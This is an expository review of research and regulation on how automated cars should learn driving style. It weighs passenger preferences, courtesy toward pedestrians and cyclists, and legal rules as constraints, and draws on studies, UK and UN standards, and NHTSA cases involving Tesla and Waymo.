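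On NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, DPO raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0. The human drivers scored 94.8. When the team simply rejected the path with the worst combined score, the average was 89.3, so the choice of pairs accounted for more than half of the gain.

This is good evidence that DPO can improve safety scores, but weak evidence about what passengers like. Comfort makes up only two of the twelve points, and every system in the comparison scored at least 99.8% on it, so the benchmark is of little use for distinguishing a pleasant ride from an unpleasant one. On Bench2Drive, which measures comfort differently, DriveDPO had the highest success rate of five systems, at 31%, but its comfort score was 27, and the highest was 46.

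Many driving systems now learn from preferences that no passenger expressed. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed methods for refining networks that have already learned to imitate human driving. They found preference pairs that came from safety rules, from AI models that interpret images and text, and from moments when an expert took over from the car. They argue that this training depends on how well the comparisons reflect human preferences and on whether the two paths being compared differ in a way that matters. One system they describe, DriveCritic, does learn from people's comparisons, though what it learns depends on who those people are.

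Yang and colleagues also warn that small differences on NAVSIM are hard to interpret. Their table includes fifteen systems that use large pretrained models and report a score on NAVSIM's first version, and fourteen of them score between 89.1 and 91.7. DriveDPO's gain of 1.2 points is almost half that range.

Calling pairwise comparisons "preferences" can be misleading. *STAGE*, for example, uses such comparisons to learn how aggressive a drive is, and someone can judge one ride more aggressive than another without wanting either.

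### Asking people who have felt the ride

In the MAVERIC study, Schrum and colleagues let people experience several driving styles in a simulator that reproduces a car's movements. Their network describes each driver with three numbers. It also learns to predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving from these numbers, so that the researchers can tell which way to shift them.

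Thirty people drove the simulator to train the network. Another 24 drove for about ten minutes in light traffic on a road with two lanes in their direction, then rode with four automated driving styles. One style copied their own. On an aggressiveness scale from 11 to 55, one was 15 points higher than their own and one was 15 points lower. The fourth was as aggressive as their own but differed in other ways, such as how close it came to the car ahead.

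The copy matched people's speed with 94% accuracy and their headway at lane changes with 80%. Participants rated the cautious version less aggressive than the copy and the aggressive version more aggressive. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. A car that copied its owner would have disappointed both groups, and a car that was always a little more cautious than its owner would have disappointed those who preferred the aggressive version.

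Schrum and colleagues looked for traits that would predict which driving style a person preferred. More conscientious people tended to find the cautious version more competent than the copy (a correlation of 0.71), and people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more. They call these results exploratory, and with 24 participants and many possible correlations, some may be due to chance. They don't yet know how far to shift the style for a given person.

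A few pairwise comparisons between the copy and its shifted versions might be enough to settle that, because the car would need to learn only one number. For someone who doesn't drive, the car could start from an average style instead of a copy.

### The cost of asking, and answers that change

Learning a full set of weights takes much longer. The 256 rides in *Preference-Adaptive Control* would take a real passenger more than four hours, and she would dislike many of the rides. Showing her videos would be faster, but she wouldn't feel the braking. Someone who occasionally takes a robotaxi is unlikely to do either.

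One way to save time is to start from the owner's driving. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses recordings of human drivers as a rough guide to what a passenger wants, because they are easy to collect, and then corrects that guide with the passenger's comparisons. This is a sensible way to combine the two views, since the drivers' habits save time and the passenger still makes the final judgment. So far the researchers have tested it only on a simulated passenger, whose true preferences they knew.

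A passenger's answers on one trip may also not apply to another. The same person may want a fast ride to the airport and a gentle one home with a sleeping child. *Preference-Adaptive Control* assumes that preferences stay the same during learning, so it would average the two into a style that suits neither trip. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) instead models a person as having several reward functions and moving between them. But each function needs its own answers, which makes the first problem worse. The car could avoid some of the guesswork by letting the passenger name the situation, as *Drive My Way* does, and then learning what she means by it from her own comparisons.

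Even a car that learned all of this would have learned only what its occupants notice and care about. A passenger who is reading may never see the person at the kerb. If she always prefers the late stop because it saves her 2.4 seconds, the car will learn from her answers to brake late, regardless of how the pedestrian feels.

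## The view that people outside the car should count in its reward

A car's driving style can make pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers wait, feel uneasy or face a slightly higher risk of injury. A passenger who dislikes the style can change the settings or travel another way, but people outside the car didn't choose it and can't switch it off. Economists call these harms external effects because they fall on people who had no say in the decision. Occupants have little reason to limit harms they don't bear, so a car that learns only from them will tend to impose too much harm on others.

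People who hold this view want the reward function to directly include the burdens the car places on people outside it, with their own weight. These burdens arise even on an uneventful trip. For example, if the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, it gets closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that everyday driving constantly redistributes risk among road users, and that simply "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the choice of how to distribute it.

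### Whose interests are at stake

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the people and organisations with a stake in how a car drives. These include passengers, buyers, taxi companies, carmakers, regulators and research funders, but also nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. The weight each deserves may differ between vehicles, and even for the same car in two regions with different values and driving cultures. An ideal design might therefore need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

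Leaving people out of the reward function works against them because, as Knox and colleagues point out, the function gives no weight to anything it omits. If nothing in it depends on a pedestrian's unease, the car will save its passenger a tenth of a second no matter how uneasy that makes the pedestrian.

Engineers can't easily fix this by setting the weights themselves. Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for automated driving and found that seven scored driving halfway to the destination and then crashing higher than staying parked. Under all nine, a car could crash as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score better by driving than by staying parked. These were research systems, and one was for a racing game, but a pedestrian's unease is much harder to score than a crash.

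The same article suggests converting every effect into money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death, using a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020. But how much people will pay to avoid a loss depends partly on how much money they have, so a rich passenger's lost seconds could outweigh a poor pedestrian's.

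### Courtesy terms

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a penalty for the inconvenience that the car causes another person:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = the other person's cost − that person's baseline cost, or zero if this is negative

The weight λ sets how much the inconvenience counts. The baseline is what the other person's cost would have been if the car had behaved differently, and subtracting it penalises the car only for inconvenience it causes. The car gets no reward for making someone better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains.

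They consider three baselines, and the choice matters at the crosswalk. With the earlier penalty of one point per second without any sign of slowing, the pedestrian loses 2.4 points if the car stops late and none if it stops early. If the car didn't stop, it would reach him after 4.8 seconds.

| Baseline | Pedestrian's baseline cost | Courtesy cost of the late stop |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 0 | 2.4 |
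| The car does whatever suits the pedestrian best | 0 | 2.4 |
| The car carries on as before | 4.8 | 0 |

If only the occupants count, the late stop loses 10.6 points and the early stop loses 11.4. The car therefore brakes early under either of the first two baselines once λ is above one third. Under the third baseline, it brakes late no matter how high λ is, because even a late stop is better for the pedestrian than no stop.

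Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation in which a human driver wanted to turn right while an automated car approached from the left. The car went first when the baseline assumed it would carry on as before, and slowed down under the other two baselines. Choosing a baseline means deciding what the other person is entitled to expect, so carrying on as before is hard to defend as the baseline at a crosswalk where pedestrians have priority.

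In other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of someone, or wait for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left. With a very high λ, the car reversed to block a third vehicle so that the driver it favoured could get through. The car was courteous to only one person, and the researchers acknowledge that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is harder.

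Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers are courteous, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of these, with and without a courtesy term, and predicted the other 53. The predictions with the term were closer to what the drivers had done. This suggests that drivers already give some weight to the person behind them, though it doesn't show that they give enough. The researchers doubt that a car should learn λ from drivers, and suggest that designers could set it higher, especially when the car is empty.

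### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how someone divides rewards between themselves and another person. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

total reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other person's reward

- At 0 degrees, only one's own reward counts.
- At 45 degrees, both rewards count equally.
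- At 90 degrees, only the other person's reward counts.

At the crosswalk, the car's own reward covers its occupants' time and comfort, and the other reward is the pedestrian's. When φ is 0 degrees, the car brakes late. At 45 degrees, it brakes early because the early stop scores −8.1 and the late stop −9.2. The switch comes at about 18 degrees, where sin(φ) is one third of cos(φ). This is the same ratio as a λ of one third, so the angle is another way of writing a weight. Unlike a courtesy term, this weighting has no baseline and gives the car credit for any improvement in the other person's situation.

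A car with a social value orientation angle of 90 degrees counts only other people's reward, so it would brake as hard as it could to spare a pedestrian a moment's doubt, whatever the effect on its passengers. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which combines the angle with a courtesy term, limits the angle to 45 degrees so that the other driver never counts for more than the car itself.

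Weighting two people's rewards equally treats them equally only if the rewards are on the same scale, and learned rewards may not be. The maximum-entropy method learns larger reward weights for people who behave more consistently. At 45 degrees, where the two rewards are weighted equally, a predictable driver could therefore count for more than an erratic one, even though losing a second may matter just as much to both.

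### Inferring what the other person wants

The car also needs an estimate of the other person's reward, which researchers usually infer from how people move. Schwarting and colleagues learned drivers' reward functions from motorway recordings. To estimate a driver's angle, their software predicts the driver's path at different angles and picks the angle whose predicted path best matches the observed one.

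They tested this on 92 merges. Compared with a model in which drivers don't respond to each other, assuming everyone was selfish reduced the prediction error by 5%, and continually updating each driver's angle reduced it by 25%. In one merge, a driver who seemed selfish dropped back to let another car in, then closed the gap and seemed selfish again. The angle is therefore useful for predicting the next few seconds, but it may not describe a lasting trait.

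Accurate predictions of people's behaviour don't show what they want, and this matters more for pedestrians than for drivers. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass may be content to wait, or may have learned that cars don't stop. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people accept shorter gaps in traffic after waiting longer. Software with data on only the crossing could infer that they don't mind close cars, when they were tired of waiting.

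*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) shows how misleading an inferred reward can be. Twenty-seven people each crossed the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the participants took small steps, and a person on board could stop the vehicle at any moment. Soni and Fox found that the participants' choices about when to give way were best explained if a collision was as bad as losing three seconds.

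Being hit by a car is far worse than a three-second delay, and a car that treated the two as equal would hit someone to save four seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure more like millions of seconds in real traffic, and suggest that participants were partly avoiding an invasion of their personal space. In all three emergency stops, the participants said they had been deliberately testing the person on board.

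Many researchers write the pedestrian's reward themselves instead of inferring it. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, assumed that pedestrians want to cross as quickly as possible. In their simulation, a car with a social value orientation of 0 degrees sped up to stop the pedestrian from crossing first, while a car at 80 degrees slowed early to let him cross. The pedestrian's reward rises with his walking speed and falls when the car is very close, so at the same distance from the car, someone who hurries across out of fear gets a higher reward than someone who strolls.

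*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) uses a similar formula, in which the pedestrian gets 40 points for reaching the other side, minus half a point per second. Neither formula measures whether the person felt safe.

### Asking people outside the car

Researchers have recently started to ask people outside automated vehicles how safe they feel. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, had ten factory workers stand still while a large automated warehouse truck drove around them. The workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened. They did so in 75% of real encounters when the truck passed closest, and in 20% when it gave them the most room.

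The workers then designed their own path for the truck in virtual reality. They tended to choose a passing distance of 1.5 to 2 metres, about the middle of the three paths they had tried, but wanted the truck to start turning as early as it did on the most cautious path. Asking for the "calm" path as a whole would have missed this combination. The study used ten people and a slow truck, so the distances don't apply to streets, but the method could.

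Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*, went further and used people's ratings to change the vehicle. Thirty-seven participants each crossed a virtual road up to 20 times, rating their trust, perceived safety, mental effort and other measures after every crossing. Software used these ratings to choose the settings for the next crossing. It adjusted only the car's external display and a spoken "Stopping" message, but the same procedure could adjust when and how hard the car brakes.

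A real car can't question every stranger it passes, and it meets most of them only once. It would have to rely on what researchers learn from a sample of pedestrians, so it might serve the average pedestrian better than one who is unusually slow or nervous.

Learning from reactions is less intrusive, but a car can use what it learns against pedestrians. The planner in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) checks whether a manoeuvre is likely to cause a particular reaction. A car could use such predictions to reassure pedestrians that they can cross, or to make them wait. Human feedback also does not always come from people outside the car. To improve collision avoidance, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues recorded brain signals from 20 people in a driving simulator (*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered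 Autonomous Vehicle Control*, 2026).

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that researchers rarely assess these controllers from the viewpoint of the drivers who encounter them. They recommend measuring those drivers' perceived safety and workload as well as whether the manoeuvre succeeds. Such tests are needed because a car can seem rude to other drivers even when its reward gives courtesy a high weight.

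### Whether people would ride in such a car

The main objection is that people may buy or hail a different car if this one gives up their time and comfort for strangers, and then the strangers don't benefit either. The San Francisco rider who now takes the more assertive Waymos downtown is one example. Pedestrians might also take advantage. Soni and Fox describe the "freezing robot problem", in which people learn that a vehicle always yields and keep stepping in front of it until it hardly moves. But even a car whose reward counts only its passengers has to stop for someone who steps out, so this problem comes mainly from the rule against collisions.

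Courtesy may also inconvenience passengers less than the objection assumes. The early stop, for instance, is slower but gentler. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, courteous vehicles could also benefit, particularly in heavy traffic. Participants in Krügel and Uhl's German survey said they would take some risk themselves for other road users. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) found that people were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves in imagined crashes, though neither this study nor the survey shows what people would buy.

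Supporters of this view also argue that human drivers already owe other people a duty of care, whatever car buyers prefer. A taxi driver can't excuse frightening a pedestrian by saying that the passenger was in a hurry. In Britain, for example, driving without reasonable consideration for other road users is an offence. If the same duty applies to every automated car, passengers can't avoid it by choosing a brand that drives less considerately. However, the duty only requires that the pedestrian's interests count for something. It doesn't determine whether his 2.4 seconds of doubt should count as much as the passenger's 2.4 seconds of delay.

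## The view that public rules should come before anyone's preference

On this view, how a car treats the people around it is a public matter, so laws and published standards should limit what it may do, whatever it has learned from anyone. Legislators could set some of these limits before any car starts learning.

A UK Government policy paper gives one reason for putting public rules first. The state licenses drivers as competent and holds them accountable for their actions, so it also needs a way to hold the organisations behind self-driving vehicles accountable. A company's private set of weights is a poor basis for that because outsiders can't see how the company traded one goal against another, whereas anyone with a speed gun can check whether a car kept to the speed limit.

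Rules also make cars easier to predict. If every car has to give way at a crosswalk, a pedestrian doesn't need to know who owns the approaching car or how that person likes to drive. The pedestrian also has priority however many people are in the car. If the car instead added up everyone's lost time, it could refuse to give way when it had enough passengers in a hurry.

### The careful and competent driver

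No list of rules covers every situation, so British law also relies on a hypothetical driver as a standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. When judging this, the transport secretary must take particular account of a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the government to write principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

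The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already judges human driving by this benchmark. The benchmark is higher than the standard of the average driver. The department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that average drivers include people who have the skill but don't always take care, and others who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted an even higher standard. The department decided against one, partly because nobody had defined it and partly because it would probably delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

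The draft has ten principles, and several affect driving style. Vehicles should obey traffic laws and speed limits, drive smoothly, behave in ways that other road users understand, and be considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. They should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department considered adding passenger wellbeing but left it to other parts of the regulations.

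Another principle is that when a company argues that its vehicle is safe by comparing it with human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company therefore couldn't defend a car that rolls through stop signs by showing that many people do the same.

The principles were still a draft in autumn 2026, after the consultation closed on 9 September. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulations.

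The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, uses almost the same phrase. In June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which require a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with a list of good behaviours, and the guidance doesn't favour either approach. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which the driver would be someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

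These standards don't settle which stop the car should make at the crosswalk. A careful and competent driver might brake early or late, although being considerate to pedestrians favours braking early. To make the car do so, somebody has to turn "considerate" into a number, for example by requiring it to start slowing at least 30 metres from a crosswalk when someone is waiting. The British department avoided numerical targets for collisions because there will be too few vehicles at first to measure collisions reliably, but a rule about where to start braking wouldn't have that problem.

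### Rules as constraints

Engineers can put a rule into a car's planning software as a penalty, which makes plans that break the rule less likely to be chosen, or as a constraint, which removes those plans entirely. With a constraint, the car picks the best of the remaining plans.

Suppose that a car has to drive 500 metres past a school where the limit is 30 km/h. If the limit is a cost, the car might use this formula:

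penalty = (weight on time × seconds) + (2 × km/h over the limit)

The table compares a passenger whose weight on time is one with a passenger who is late for work and has a weight of two.

| Speed | Time | Penalty, ordinary trip | Penalty, late for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 60 seconds | 60 | 120 |
| 40 km/h | 45 seconds | 65 | 110 |
| 50 km/h | 36 seconds | 76 | 112 |

On the ordinary trip, the car keeps to the limit. When the passenger is late, driving at 40 km/h has the lowest penalty, so the car speeds past the school. Engineers could raise the penalty for speeding, but the penalty for lateness would still outweigh it if the passenger were in a big enough hurry. This matters most for cars that learn, because nobody knows in advance how large the learned weight on time will be.

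If the limit is a constraint, the software solves a different problem:

choose the drive with the lowest penalty, among drives that never exceed 30 km/h

The car now drives at 30 km/h for both passengers. The late passenger's preference can still affect how quickly it pulls away or which route it takes. A constraint against collisions would also stop the car in the earlier example from hitting a parked obstacle.

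A car that treats rules as constraints can get stuck. If a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a line that the car may not cross, the car can't proceed without breaking a rule and may wait for hours. Engineers can rank the rules so that the car breaks the least important one first, but someone has to choose the ranking. The car also can't rule out every collision, because somebody could always run into the road. It therefore needs a maximum acceptable risk, and setting that maximum means trading safety against progress. The advantage is that a regulator can make this trade once and publish it.

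The same distinction applies to judging a whole fleet. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that an acceptable vehicle must meet other criteria besides causing less harm overall than human drivers, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently. Waymo's record shows why this might matter. Company research cited by the Department for Transport found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. But Transport Topics (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. If total harm were the only criterion, the fleet would be acceptable despite both problems.

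### Tesla's speed profiles

In a case involving Tesla and the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the law in effect overrode a common driving habit. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because Full Self-Driving let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Many human drivers do this, but it is illegal. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

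In October 2025 Tesla added two "speed profiles", which let the driver choose how the software drives. "Sloth" drove more slowly and changed lanes more cautiously than the existing Chill profile. Tesla said that "Mad Max" drove faster and changed lanes more often than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Reports soon described cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA asked Tesla for information. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the company hadn't immediately responded, but had reposted a message recommending Mad Max to people who were running late.

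Earlier that month NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light at an intersection and then crashed. NHTSA later sent Tesla a detailed request for information about red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road, improper lane use and railway crossings. This investigation concerns Full Self-Driving in general, so the 58 reports aren't evidence about Mad Max.

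In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened the petition for review on 9 October, according to its case summary, *ODI Resume* (2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites three social media videos. The summary lists no crashes or injuries.

NHTSA is still deciding whether to grant the petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, and it hasn't found that any of them did. The headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) is easy to misread on this point. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) is more exact. The agency's request for information about Mad Max wasn't a finding either. NHTSA routinely makes such requests after reports of questionable driving, as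 Carrier Management (2025) noted when the agency asked about videos of Tesla's first robotaxis. In the wider investigation, however, the agency stated that Full Self-Driving had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws".

The cases also differ in who is responsible. Mad Max is a Level 2 feature, and NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. A robotaxi passenger isn't driving, so she can't be responsible if the car speeds past a school. The new UN rules follow the same division. They don't apply to assisted systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* points out, and a separate regulation covers those.

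Holding the driver responsible for speeding makes sense if she chooses the speed, but less sense if she chooses a profile and the software then picks a speed above the limit, because Tesla designed the profile. A supporter of public rules would require every profile to stay within the speed limit. The Mad Max profile could still accelerate harder and change lanes more often than the Sloth profile.

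### The cyclist and the double line

Strict rules can also produce driving that hardly anybody wants. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, studied such a case by interviewing 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. In an online questionnaire, the experts first answered open questions about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

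From the answers to the open questions, the team identified 13 categories of reasons for how a car should drive. They fall roughly into four groups:

- Safety covers minimising risk and continuously monitoring the road.
- Law and society covers traffic rules, social legitimacy, fairness, local norms and the environment.
- The trip and the people it affects covers efficiency, comfort, acceptance by users and the public, and interaction with other road users.
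- The human driver's role covers warnings before a handover and not relying on constant attention.

When the team asked what would happen next in the video, some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, mostly because its makers program it to obey the law and avoid risk. Others expected the person in the car to take control and overtake. In that case a law-abiding car wouldn't prevent the offence, because the human would commit it. In a robotaxi nobody could take control, so the passenger would have to wait.

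Some experts also volunteered opinions on what the car should do. Only one, the group's specialist in the law on automated vehicles, argued that it should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the line and overtake. They worried about delays and frustration behind the car, and some pointed out that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable. Both sides put safety first, but one expert saw staying behind as the way to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought that holding up traffic also created risks.

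Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always has priority. Obeying the law is the default. The car may depart from the letter of the law when strict compliance would defeat important aims such as efficiency or comfort, but only within careful limits and if it remains fully safe.

The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25 km/h, the car takes 4.3 seconds to get from 15 metres behind the cyclist to 15 metres in front, and covers 60 metres in that time. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 60, so the overtaking car needs at least 120 metres of clear road, plus a margin. Road authorities tend to paint double lines where drivers can't see that far. An empty lane in the video therefore doesn't show that overtaking would be safe.

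The interviews are also limited evidence of what cars should do. The team asked the experts to predict what would happen, so opinions about what should happen came only from experts who volunteered them. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, and nobody took part as an ordinary cyclist or passenger. The experts also ranked the wishes of the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority, but the researchers left those answers for later work.

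Someone who puts public rules first can accept that obeying the double line is sometimes a poor choice and still object to letting the car decide when to cross it. One expert thought cars should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be riskier. A company could use the same argument to defend Mad Max. Legislators could instead write exceptions into the rules. As another expert mentioned, British law already lets drivers cross the line to overtake cyclists travelling at 10 mph or less. Legislators could extend this exception to faster cyclists when the car detects enough clear road, and engineers could program that distance as a constraint. Suryana and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider allowing this kind of flexibility within regulated bounds.

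Better exceptions would still leave some conflicts unresolved. The car waiting behind the cyclist has to choose how far back to stay. The passenger may want it close enough to pass at the first opportunity, and the cyclist may want it much further away. If both distances are safe and legal, the car needs some other way to choose between them.

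## Do people want to be driven the way they drive?

Copying an owner's habits makes sense only if people want to be driven the way they drive. Researchers usually test this by recording people's driving, playing it back to them later as an automated ride, and checking whether they prefer it to other rides.

A person's own style is her driving as measured, and her perceived own style is how she believes she drives. The two can differ, since a driver who keeps a one-second headway may think she leaves plenty of room. The style she prefers as a passenger may match either or neither.

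### Replays in disguise

Basu and colleagues tested 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each drove a simulated 9.6-mile (15 km) route, sitting at a table with a gaming steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later date, the students returned to ride as passengers through four situations from that route. These were two lane changes around a slower car on an expressway and two turns at a city intersection.

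The participants experienced each situation in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had demonstrated. They rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. None of them knew that one of the rides was a replay of their own driving.

In a pilot, people had recognised replays of their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To prevent this, the team adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the other cars, mixed up the order of the situations, and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble on the expressway.

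To put all the styles on one scale, the researchers gave each a defensiveness score. For every measure, such as headway or speed in a turn, they calculated how many standard deviations a person was from the group's average, counting longer gaps and lower speeds as positive, and then averaged the results. Suppose the group's average headway is 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its average turning speed is 30 km/h with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who keeps a headway of 2.5 seconds and turns at 25 km/h gets +1 on both measures, for a score of 1. With the same headway but a turning speed of 35 km/h, the results would be +1 and −1, for a score of zero, the same as for a person who is average on every measure.

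Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, but six of the 15 never preferred a different style. The difference between participants' own style and the one they preferred was statistically significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the lane changes, several participants had driven more cautiously than the researchers' defensive car, and participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One of the cautious drivers complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

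Participants had only a limited ability to recognise their own driving. Depending on the situation, between 46% and 67% failed to pick out their own ride as the one closest to how they drove, compared with the 75% expected from guessing among four rides. The correlation between the defensiveness of their actual driving style and that of the style they perceived as their own was only 0.40.

But between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the ride they thought was closest to their own driving. The correlation between the style they preferred and the style they thought was their own was 0.86. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

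The causation could also run the other way. Someone who has just enjoyed a ride may decide that it resembled her own driving, because few people think of themselves as rough drivers. Participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### How far to trust the result

The sample of fifteen students was small and unrepresentative, and the analysis overstated its effective size. The researchers counted each person's results in the four situations as separate data points, and added extra ones when someone rated two styles equally highly. But one person's four results are likely to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.3, the test statistic would fall from 2.58 to about 1.9, just short of statistical significance.

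The choice of styles was also narrow. In the two situations where the effect appeared, the defensive car was far more cautious than almost all the participants. Somebody who wanted a slightly longer gap than her own had to choose either a much longer one or no increase. The experiment can therefore suggest whether people want a car to drive more or less cautiously than they do, but not by how much.

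The simulator didn't move, which affects both halves of the experiment. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, point out that people who can't feel the car's movements tend to drive too fast and accelerate too hard. The students may therefore have driven more aggressively in the recordings than they do every day. If so, some of those who preferred a gentler ride may have preferred the way they normally drive.

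### Steering on a rural road

Haselberger and colleagues began an experiment with 42 people in Germany in a moving simulator, but ten had to stop because of motion sickness. The other 32 steered along five kilometres of winding rural road while the simulator controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded them.

Participants then rode in a replay of their own steering and in three computer-driven styles, in dry weather and in rain. The "passive" style accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming trucks. The "sportive" style cut corners and took bends harder. The researchers based these two on the 15th and 85th percentiles of real drivers. The "rail" style aimed for the middle of the lane.

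| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Rail | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Own replay | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Sportive | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The passive style did better than people's own steering on both measures. When asked at the end, 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised the replay of their own driving, 59% said they had noticed some similarity, and 23% said they had noticed none.

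This study supports Basu and colleagues' main finding, with twice as many people and better equipment. Its own weakness is that half the participants had never driven a simulator before, so their replays probably included wobbles and late corrections that the computer-driven styles didn't have. Participants who disliked their replays may have been reacting to these errors rather than to their own driving style. Comparing each replay with a cleaned-up version of the same person's steering would have helped to settle this.

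The low recognition rate is also ambiguous. Only 47% of participants said they had clearly noticed differences between the styles, so some may have known how they steer but found the rides too similar to tell apart.

### Natural but not comfortable

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, asked about comfort and similarity on separate days so that one answer was less likely to influence the other. Twenty-four people aged 20 to 49 rode the same five-mile route six times in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. They rated three driving styles for comfort on one day and for "naturalness" on the other, giving a number from −5 to +5 at each beep. The researchers defined a natural style as the one closest to the participant's own driving, so the naturalness ratings measure how similar participants thought each style was to their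 own.

Two of the styles were recordings of real drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a neural network trained on the driving of ten other people. This third style scored lowest on naturalness and, in the ratings during the ride, on comfort. The team attributes this partly to the small amount of training data, so the result is weak evidence about computer-driven styles in general.

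The odds of a higher comfort rating were four times as great for the defensive recording as for the aggressive one, but the odds of a higher naturalness rating were only 1.9 times as great. Participants also completed a questionnaire on sensation seeking, the appetite for intense and risky experiences. The 11 people with the highest scores found the two recordings about equally natural but still found the defensive one more comfortable.

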